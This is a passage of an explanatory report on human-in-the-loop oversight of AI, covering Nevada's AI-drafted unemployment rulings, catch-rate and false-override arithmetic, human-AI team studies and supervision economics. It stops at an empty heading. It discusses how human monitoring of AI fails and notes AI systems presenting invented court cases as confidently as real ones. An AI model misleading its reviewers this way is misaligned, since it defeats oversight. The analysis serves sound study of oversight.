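# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: what it can and cannot guarantee for jobs and accountability

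## What human-in-the-loop oversight is and what it is said to protect

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that an AI system's output takes effect only after a person has approved it. The output may be a diagnosis, a loan decision, a piece of code or a letter. Companies and governments that hand work to AI often promise to keep such a person in place, usually to preserve jobs, to keep somebody answerable for the result, or both.

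Unemployment appeals in the US state of Nevada are an example of human-in-the-loop oversight. A person who disputes a decision about unemployment benefits gets a hearing before an appeals referee, a state employee with legal knowledge who hears the evidence and writes a ruling. During the pandemic the backlog of appeals passed 40,000 cases, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state's employment department (DETR) turned to Google for a tool that reads the hearing record, compares it with state and federal law and drafts the ruling. The referee must approve the draft before it takes effect. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026).

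When the department tried the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes missed part of the file. Sewell said both faults had since been fixed. The contract with Google requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At exactly that rate, a caseload the size of the old backlog would contain about 4,000 wrong drafts, and the referees would have to find them.

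### Where the person stands

In this report, the reviewer is the person assigned to check an AI system's outputs or actions, whatever their job title. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the provider is the organisation that built it. In Nevada, the reviewer is the referee, the deployer is DETR, and the provider is Google.

The referee is in the loop because no ruling goes out without the referee's signature. If DETR instead let the tool issue rulings by itself while a supervisor watched and could stop or reverse them, the supervisor would be on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by their causal role. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without them. A person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override its output. Rulings would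 therefore stop if the referee were off sick, but would continue with nobody watching if the supervisor were.

In review after the fact, a person reads logs or finished decisions at intervals and can correct a mistake only once it has had some effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read stored conversations between students and an AI system and give feedback on the AI's answers after the students have seen them. A Nevada equivalent would be an auditor who reviews fifty of last month's rulings. The auditor might well spot a wrong one, but the claimant would have gone a month without money.

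People can also set the rules in advance and then look only at overall results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "over the loop". Nevada does this in part, through the 90 percent threshold and a 2024 state policy that forbids agencies to create discriminatory content with AI or to feed it personal data without anonymising it. Such rules cover every case with little effort, but nobody applying them looks at individual claimants. The paper recommends tiers of oversight based on what is at stake, with individual approval kept for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

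Sources use the terms for human oversight inconsistently. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-command" beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, defines oversight more broadly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its definition requires that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it includes review before an output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person has to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise an attack, and to machine learning, where people's responses are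 used as training material.

Businesses use the term even more loosely. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, from March 2025, found three meanings among technology companies. A person may give an AI assistant its instructions. A person may take over at set moments, as when OpenAI's Operator, a tool that booked tables and bought tickets online, handed control back for the user to enter passwords and payment details. Or a person may review the finished work. Only the third meaning requires the person to check what the AI does, so a company can have a "human in the loop" who only gives instructions.

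### Tasks and jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over some of them without the job disappearing. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, shows how the referee's bundle divides. The tool condenses the case record, picks out the legal points and recommends a decision. The referee still judges whether witnesses are credible, interprets the law where it is unclear and decides the case. The entry describes the tool as built to "empower, not replace" referees. (It also reports turnaround times cut by up to 75 percent, although in March 2026 the department was still weeks away from rolling the tool out, because its accuracy had fallen short.)

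Whether the referees keep their jobs depends not only on how tasks are divided, but also on how much work there is and what the employer does with the time saved. Suppose a complicated appeal takes two hours to hear and four to write up, and the tool reduces the writing to half an hour of checking. Each appeal then takes two and a half hours of a referee's time instead of six. If the number of appeals stays the same, the department can manage with fewer than half the referees. If 40,000 people are waiting, it can use the same tool, keep every referee and work through the queue.

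### The jobs argument

The argument that oversight protects employment runs as follows:

1. AI systems make mistakes.
2. Somebody has to find and correct those mistakes, and it has to be a person.
3. Checking is work, and employers have to pay for it.
4. So people keep their jobs.

Few people state the case for human oversight this plainly. They tend to offer parts of it as reassurance. In the Axios article, Allan Thygesen, chief executive of the electronic-signature company Docusign, said that systems must have "checkpoints for human experience and judgment". George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work, because the technology is probabilistic. Paula Goldman, chief ethics officer at Salesforce, said, "Humans aren't always rowing the boat — but we're very much steering the ship." Kelly Monahan, who runs the research institute at the freelance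 marketplace Upwork, linked oversight to employment by naming it as one of the skills that workers will need.

*Why AI Won't Replace Us* (Klaskin, 2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a professional body for computer security, gives a fuller statement. It starts with a question people ask when they meet someone who works in AI, whether AI will take their job. It answers first by pointing to AI errors, such as when Google's Bard chatbot falsely claimed that the James Webb telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. It then calls human oversight "non-negotiable" and ends with new occupations, including AI ethics specialists and managers of human-AI collaboration. Klaskin is a data scientist at Andesite, which has its own AI product, and the piece is better read as one practitioner's view than as the profession's.

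The first premise is safe enough for now. The second depends on the unstated assumption that people are better at finding the mistakes than another machine would be. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that we are used to trusting humans but that "not all humans are trustworthy". The largest gap is between the third premise and the conclusion. If checking is work, there will be some work, but not necessarily as much as before, and it may not go to the people who did the old work. AI ethics specialists, for example, are unlikely to be retrained appeals referees.

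The promise to keep a human in the loop may also be temporary. Axios ended its coverage by suggesting that it might turn out to be "just a placeholder". Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

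Others defend jobs for different reasons. Local 4041 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, the union that represents Nevada's state workers, told The Nevada Independent that the state must not let AI replace its workers' knowledge and judgment. The union did mention errors and bias, but it was demanding that the state act a certain way, whereas the executives were making a forecast. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, goes further. As The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) summarises it, profit cannot justify the systematic elimination of human labour, because work is a source of dignity as well as income, and governments and companies owe displaced workers retraining and protection. Unlike the executives' forecast, that position would hold even if AI never made a mistake.

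### The accountability argument

The second argument is shorter:

1. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
2. A person who approves the decision can.
3. So if a person has to approve every decision, somebody is always responsible.

Answering for a decision means explaining it when someone challenges it, correcting it if it was wrong, and bearing the consequences if it was careless. This matters in practice in Nevada because a claimant's case may end up in court. DETR's award entry accordingly says that referees keep "full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case". Klaskin writes more generally that when an AI system causes harm, responsibility "ultimately falls to humans", and asks organisations to specify who reviews what and how people can appeal.

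The most prominent recent advocate of the first premise is Pope Leo XIV. His encyclical, as quoted in the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, states that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences". He returned to the theme in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address on 30 October to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

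Two of the address's five points directly concern responsibility. The Pope said that machines are tools, not persons, and that granting them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility. In the English wording given by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, this would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". He also said that some decisions must never be delegated, giving the examples of a person placed on a target list and a person entered in a border-control database, either of whom may be reduced to a data point. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must therefore stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

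Those adjectives describe much more than a signature. The Pope also extends responsibility beyond the last person to handle a decision. In a passage from Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, he calls for responsibility to be defined at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it "for concrete decisions". In the October address, he asked for shared standards, independent supervision and remedies for harm. Deployers tend to use a narrower version of the argument, in which the referee is accountable because the referee signed.

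### What both arguments take for granted

Both arguments hold only if oversight is effective, meaning that the reviewer has the information, time, skill, motive and power to correct a wrong output. Oversight is hollow if a reviewer is formally in place but changes almost none of the wrong outputs.

Nevada's estimates of how long a human takes to review an AI-drafted unemployment appeal decision vary widely. In 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the tool needs two minutes to produce a decision and the referee another three to five to check it. He thought that was enough because the referee had sat through the hearing. In 2026 a spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that review could add between 10 and 30 minutes. By the department's account, a simple ruling took only 10 or 15 minutes to write without AI, so a careful review could use up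 all the time saved on easy cases. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who concluded that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". That looks right for short rulings, but it is too strong for an appeal that once took a day to write up.

If the referee signs without checking, the argument that oversight protects jobs no longer holds. The post may survive for a while, perhaps because the law requires a signature, but the employer is then paying for a formality and has a strong incentive to spend less on it. The accountability argument also fails, because a claimant can still complain to the referee named on the ruling, but the referee cannot give reasons for a judgement they never made. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, asks whether the "mere presence" of human intervention in automated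 decisions implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS says that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that deployers should not use that person to deflect accountability for what the system does.

The opposing claim is that oversight will normally become a formality once AI works at scale. Mitchell and colleagues make this claim about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running commands or editing files. They argue that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. If they are right, a human can stay in the loop indefinitely while doing less and less of the checking and bearing less and less of the responsibility that was meant to come with it.

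## How a human check catches an error, and when it adds errors

A reviewer corrects a wrong output only if several things go right in turn. Take a draft ruling from Nevada's appeals tool that cites the wrong law:

1. The draft reaches a referee before it takes effect.
2. The referee recognises that the citation is wrong.
3. The referee decides to override the draft instead of letting it pass.
4. The referee has the power and the time to replace it.

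If any step fails, the wrong ruling goes out. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that review corrects, is therefore a product of four probabilities:

catch rate = P(a reviewer sees the output) × P(recognises the error, having seen it) × P(decides to override, having recognised it) × P(succeeds, having decided)

All four concern wrong outputs only, and each one after the first is conditional on the step before it. The conditioning matters because failures tend to occur together. A referee who is behind schedule is less likely to spot a wrong citation and to have time to rewrite the ruling. If the state measured how often its referees spot errors on a quiet afternoon and put that figure into the formula, it would probably overstate the catch rate.

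Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs and 1 percent of them (10,000) are wrong. Reviewers look at half of all outputs, so they see 5,000 of the errors. They recognise half of those (2,500), decide to override 80 percent of the errors they recognise (2,000), and succeed in 90 percent of those attempts (1,800). They therefore correct 18 percent of all errors, although no single step has a success rate below one half. If they tried to override every error they recognised and always succeeded, they would still correct only 2,500. If they recognised every error they saw, with the other rates unchanged, they would correct 3,600.

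Human review fixes fewer errors when the AI misses them or when reviewers fail to correct them, and it makes little difference which. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the US food-benefit programme with an AI that flags 80 percent of the payment errors it could detect and reviewers who correct 80 percent of the real errors among the flagged cases. Together they fix 64 percent of the detectable errors. When either rate alone fell to 60 percent, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target for payment errors by checking only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI never flagged, raised that number to 24 or 25.

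### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions a person must meet if their oversight is to reduce risk. They need causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects (a broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option"). They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. They also need the self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they have to want to do the job properly.

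These conditions map fairly well onto the steps. Recognising an error depends mostly on epistemic access, deciding to override it on intentions, and making the override take effect on causal power. Self-control matters throughout. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The job is so dull that the person's mind wanders, and they miss things they were able to see. Sterz and colleagues also describe how someone can recognise an error and still not decide to override it. If reviewers must file a report after every override and expect to have trouble justifying it, they may let the output stand.

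The four conditions describe the person doing the check, but not how many outputs reach that person. A referee who fully met all four but saw only half the drafts would catch at most half the errors. The multiplication doesn't show who is to blame for the errors that get through. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. On that view, a referee who had no way of knowing that a draft was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, even if they signed it.

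*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and divides recognition into two parts, noticing a cue and interpreting it correctly. A radiologist may overlook a faint patch on a scan, or may see it and think it harmless. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A clearer display or an alert helps with the overlooked patch, while the misread one calls for training and feedback on past cases.

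### When review adds errors

Reviewers sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one, a mistake called a false override. In the example, reviewers see 495,000 correct outputs. If they spoil 1 percent of them, they add 4,950 errors while removing 1,800, and the total rises from 10,000 to 13,150. More review by the same people would raise the total further. If they checked every output, they would correct 3,600 errors but add 9,900.

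The general condition is easy to derive. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output they see, and f the chance that they spoil a right one. For any output under review, the chance that it is wrong and the reviewer corrects it is d × e. The chance that it is right and the reviewer spoils it is f × (1 − e). Review reduces the number of errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

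In the example, d is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36. The left side is 0.0036 and the right side is 0.0099, so review fails the test. The condition can be rearranged as d/f > (1 − e)/e. When the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. When it is wrong 1 percent of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely, and at 0.1 percent, more than 999 times. In the table, only the AI's error rate changes, while d and f stay the same.

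| AI error rate | Wrong outputs among 500,000 reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Highest f at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 | 4% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 4,950 | 0.36% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 180 | 4,995 | 0.036% |

These reviewers help when the AI makes many errors, but once its error rate drops below about 2.7 percent, they add more errors than they catch. Nevada's contract tolerates one wrong draft in ten, and at that rate they would catch many more errors than they add.

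In practice, d and f would change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that better AI makes the remaining errors rarer and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so d may fall just as the condition becomes harder to meet. Reviewers who come to trust the system will also override it less often, which lowers f. The kind of error also strongly affects f. A reviewer who looks up a statute will almost never replace a correct citation with a wrong one, but a reviewer who second-guesses a borderline judgement could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. The condition also depends on the error rate among the outputs that reviewers actually see, so it is easier to meet if doubtful outputs are more likely to be sent for review.

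Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. If missing a wrong output does more than 2.75 times as much harm as spoiling a correct one, the reviewers in the example are worth having, leaving aside what they cost.

To know whether human review helps, an organisation has to measure both the machine errors that reviewers miss and the errors that they add. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes sorting review results into four groups: machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors they accepted, correct outputs they changed, and unclear cases they passed on. A count of overrides alone doesn't separate corrections from changes to correct outputs.

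A high detection rate can be just as misleading. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a test in which the reviewers were AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When a model reviewed its own work, it detected more errors than any other reviewer in the test, yet accuracy did not improve significantly because only 15 percent of its rejections led to a useful repair. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors, but 43 percent of its rejections led to a repair, and it produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The self-reviewing model also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, 18 in all. This did little damage only because the answering model kept 15 of them. If it had changed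 all 18, accuracy would have fallen below the level without any review. The power to override therefore raises f as well as d, and giving a poor reviewer more authority can make the results worse.

### What experiments and court records show

The largest body of evidence on whether people improve on AI comes from experiments that compare a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

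That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. One of the underlying experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In classifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone managed only 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63 percent, in the bird task. In the hotel review task, they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are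 good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed losses when people had to choose among fixed options, as they do when approving or rejecting an output. The combinations showed a gain when people had to create something, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall loss may also depend on the period studied. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that there is no effect in either direction when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

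Later evidence on generative AI again shows combinations of people and AI doing worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, screen and read the newer literature, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two, or 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the AI they tested is generally older and weaker than what deployers now use.

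An important objection is that these experiments gave people unusually little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained itself but people got no feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to score about 0.3 above it, though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference.

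Working reviewers have more practice than experimental subjects, but they often get no better feedback on their decisions. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have behaved well if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant and were free to ignore them. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

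NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The better judges had no more years of experience than the others, but they seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's drug problems or ability to pay bail. The weaker judges became stricter with everyone after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious felony while on release. A referee in Nevada who has watched the witnesses testify also knows something the tool may not, which is a better reason than seniority alone to expect useful overrides.

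### The Swedish mammography trial

AI help does not automatically improve medical work. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 percent of them by one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

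In the Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

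Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 percent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 percent) without it, according to the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. An interim analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial established only that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on that measure.

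A count of errors can also mislead, because missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back for more tests. In the trial's AI group, a specificity of 98.5 percent means roughly 800 false alarms, on top of 82 missed cancers. A machine that declared every woman healthy would have made only 420 errors, but all of them would have been missed cancers.

The result is encouraging for human oversight in general, because it shows that radiologists working with AI can find more cancers, with much less reading, than radiologists working without it. But no group had the AI reading alone, so the trial could not measure how many AI errors the radiologists caught, or whether they caught more than they added. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals, since the method "still requires at least one human radiologist". The trial could not test whether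 that radiologist was necessary, because its design required one. The result is also limited to moderately to highly experienced radiologists using one AI system on one type of mammography machine.

Other studies do measure AI alone, and they make it less certain how much the radiologist adds. In separate Swedish research covered by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed on a par with two radiologists. A British study of 115,973 past mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's system with the first of the usual human readers. The AI found 54.1 percent of cancers and the reader 43.7 percent, but the follow-up was long enough that the total included many cancers no one could have seen at the time. The AI also raised false alarms for 5.7 percent of healthy women, against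 4.8 percent for the reader, which left errors for a human check to remove. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, they found that its alarm threshold needed recalibration because the new data differed from the old. A radiologist checking one mammogram at a time could easily miss that kind of problem.

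## The comparison with a senior who supervises junior staff

People already answer for work they did not do. A law firm partner signs a brief that an associate drafted, and a senior doctor is responsible for patients whom residents (doctors in training) examine and treat. Neither redoes all the work, since that would defeat the purpose of having juniors. Clients, patients and courts accept this arrangement, and both the senior and the junior have jobs. On this view, an AI system is another junior, and a referee in Nevada who approves its drafts is like a partner signing an associate's brief.

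Good supervisors don't check everything their junior staff do, so the comparison answers the most obvious objection to human oversight, which is that nobody can check everything.

### How a senior supervises without redoing the work

A partner closely reads the argument the case depends on and skims the rest. How much she skims depends on the associate's record. She may go through a new associate's first brief line by line, and two years later read only the difficult parts. The associate also raises doubts ("I can't find a case that supports this point"), which direct her to the places most likely to be wrong. Associates have reasons to be careful, since they can lose a promotion or their licence over a bad mistake. They also learn from corrections, so the partner usually doesn't have to make the same one twice.

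Of these, the questions save the partner the most time. Suppose an associate writes 100 documents, 10 of them with a serious error, and brings the partner the 12 that seem doubtful. If those 12 include 8 of the bad ones, the partner can catch 80 percent of the errors by reading 12 percent of the work. Twelve documents picked at random would contain only one or two of the bad ones.

### The arithmetic of supervision

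The economist Luis Garicano set out the standard theory of this arrangement in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). He showed that when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem, it makes sense for production workers to learn the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, described his own job that way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard applied the idea to thousands of American law offices, where a hierarchy lets a firm apply a partner's knowledge to more cases.

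The theory yields a simple formula for the span of control, the number of workers one supervisor can handle. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, set it out as follows. Each worker attempts one problem per unit of time, say a day, and solves a share z of them alone. Each unsolved problem takes up a fraction h of the supervisor's day. With n workers there are n(1 − z) unsolved problems a day, and the supervisor's day is full when

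h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If each request for help takes a tenth of the supervisor's day (h = 0.1), the supervisor can handle ten requests a day. When each worker faces one problem a day and solves 80 percent of problems alone, one supervisor can oversee 50 workers, and that number rises to 500 if workers solve 98 percent alone. The supervisor is no busier than before but is responsible for ten times as much work.

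The formula is encouraging when applied to AI because it implies that better systems make human supervision easier and that one competent person could oversee hundreds of agents.

### When the junior does not know when to ask

The formula assumes that workers who cannot solve a problem know it and ask for help, so nobody in the model hands in a wrong answer that looks right.

Suppose instead that workers recognise only half of their failures. Five hundred workers who solve 98 percent of problems still fail on ten a day, but now they ask about five and submit the other five as finished work. The supervisor has half the day free, so by the formula she could take on another 500 workers. She would then have ten requests a day, and there would be ten errors a day that she never hears about. A worker who never asked for help would appear to need no supervision.

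If supervisors cannot rely on being asked, they have to check finished work. Let c be the fraction of a day it takes to establish whether one finished task is right, with each wrong one taking a further h to fix. A supervisor who checks everything can then handle

n = 1/(c + h(1 − z))

With c at 0.05 and h still at 0.1, the span looks very different.

| Share of problems the worker solves | Span if workers always know when to ask | Span if the supervisor checks everything |
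|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 14 |
| 98% | 500 | 19 |
| 99.8% | 5,000 | 20 |

Most of the benefit of a better worker is lost because the supervisor spends nearly all her time confirming that good work is good. In this example, the span can never exceed 20, however good the worker gets. Selective checking can raise that limit, but only if the supervisor has a reliable way to know which work to check.

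### What happens when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this economy. Firms can rent as many AI agents as they want to pay for. The agents all have the same knowledge, and firms can use them either to do routine work or to help others with hard problems. The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows.

The comparison with junior staff fits well when the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker. The AI then takes over routine work and pushes people towards problem solving. The most knowledgeable people supervise AI agents and earn more. The people who stay in routine work get help from less able supervisors than before, because the best ones now supervise AI agents.

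If the AI knows as much as the people who used to be supervisors, some of them move back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to the AI instead of to a senior. The most knowledgeable people still gain, because they can use AI for routine work and concentrate on problems it cannot solve.

In both cases the AI falls short of the best humans. When Ide and Talamàs let it match them, the most knowledgeable people lose from its arrival. The AI can then solve every problem in the model, so there are no exceptions left to bring to a human. (The model cannot represent AI that is better still, because its scale stops there.)

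In the model, no person supervises an AI that knows more than they do, because a firm would gain nothing from it. Firms also never use one AI agent to supervise another, because the supervising agent could solve only the problems that the first had already solved.

In the model, the most a firm can pay someone to supervise AI agents is the span of control multiplied by the gap in knowledge, which is the share of problems that person can solve minus the share the AI can solve. For a person who can solve 99 percent of problems, with h at 0.1, if the AI solves 80 percent, the limit is 50 × 0.19, or the value of 9.5 solved problems a day. If the AI solves 98 percent, the span is ten times as large, but the limit falls to 500 × 0.01, or 5. If the AI also solves 99 percent, the limit is zero.

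These results come from a theoretical model, and some of its assumptions favor human workers. The model rules out unemployment by assuming that there is always more work than people and machines can do. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The model also assumes that everybody's knowledge is perfectly observable, but a deployer may not know how often a system fails on a new kind of case. Finally, the model includes only supervisors who solve problems, so a person employed to approve an output or answer for it later adds nothing, although a legislature might have good reasons to require one.

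### Where the comparison breaks down

The span formula gives a number of workers, but a supervisor is limited by the number of problems. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. At ten times human speed, an agent that solves 98 percent of its problems brings the supervisor as many requests per day as ten equally good people would. The span drops from 500 to 50, the same as for human workers who solve 80 percent. At a hundred times human speed, the span is 5, so saying that one person oversees 500 agents would overstate it by a factor of a hundred. This is not an argument against using AI, because the supervisor can still support 500 attempted problems a day.

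The difference in how juniors and AI systems show uncertainty matters more. A junior who is unsure often hesitates, asks, or writes a vague paragraph that an experienced reader recognises as a sign of trouble. An AI system can present an invented court case as confidently as a real one. Deployers can build systems that flag doubtful outputs, and a good flag would alert the supervisor as a junior's questions do. But the flag has to be tested on the system's own errors, because if it misses half of them, the supervisor still can't tell which unflagged outputs are wrong.

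Juniors also make different mistakes. If one of 50 associates misunderstands a filing deadline, one fiftieth of the firm's work is at risk, and a colleague may well notice. If all 50 use the same AI model and it gets the deadline wrong, the mistake can turn up across the whole firm, and a second copy of the model is a poor check. Ide and Talamàs make a related economic point that AI introduces a large population of identical agents, whereas people in large groups always differ in what they have learned from experience. One advantage of this sameness is that once somebody finds the error, the firm knows to look for it everywhere. One correction to the system can also fix every copy, whereas a partner might have to explain the deadline separately to each of the 50 associates.

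An associate has a career to protect, and so has a personal stake in getting a particular brief right. Nobody on the AI's side has that stake, although the company that sells the AI has a reason to reduce errors overall because it could lose its reputation and the contract. An associate usually remembers a correction, while an AI system repeats the mistake unless somebody changes its instructions, gives it access to the correction or trains it again. Supervision also trains associates, who may eventually become partners, so a firm that replaces them with AI has to find its future partners somewhere else.

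Finally, partners usually know more about law than first-year associates, and senior doctors more about medicine than residents, so a quick check from them has some value. When the AI is better at the task than the person checking it, a quick check can make the result worse, as it did in the hotel review experiment.

### Managers who know less than their staff

A good reply to this last point is that managers often supervise people far more expert than they are. A hospital director may know little about heart surgery, and the head of an engineering company may not be able to follow the calculations for a bridge. We don't consider their supervision worthless for that reason, so it seems unfair to demand that a reviewer outperform the AI.

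The hospital director, however, supervises the surgeon without approving each incision. The director looks at how many of the surgeon's patients die or come back with complications, compares the figures with other surgeons', asks another surgeon to review the cases that went badly, and relies on a licensing body to have tested the surgeon's competence. The director can also ask the surgeon to explain a decision and notice if the explanation keeps changing.

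Much of this has an equivalent for AI. A deployer can test a system before using it, track its results, bring in outside specialists and write accuracy requirements into the contract, as Nevada did. The deployer doesn't need to know more than the system to use these methods, but somebody must be able to observe the results. It is usually clear within weeks whether a surgeon's patients have recovered, but when a person wrongly loses an unemployment appeal and gives up, the error never appears in the statistics.

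The reply therefore supports overseeing the system as a whole better than it supports approving individual outputs. A hospital director who had to countersign every operation in progress would not help the patients. The director also shares the blame for operations with the surgeon, who is personally answerable to patients and the licensing body. An AI system cannot share blame with its supervisor in this way.

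### Lawyers and invented citations

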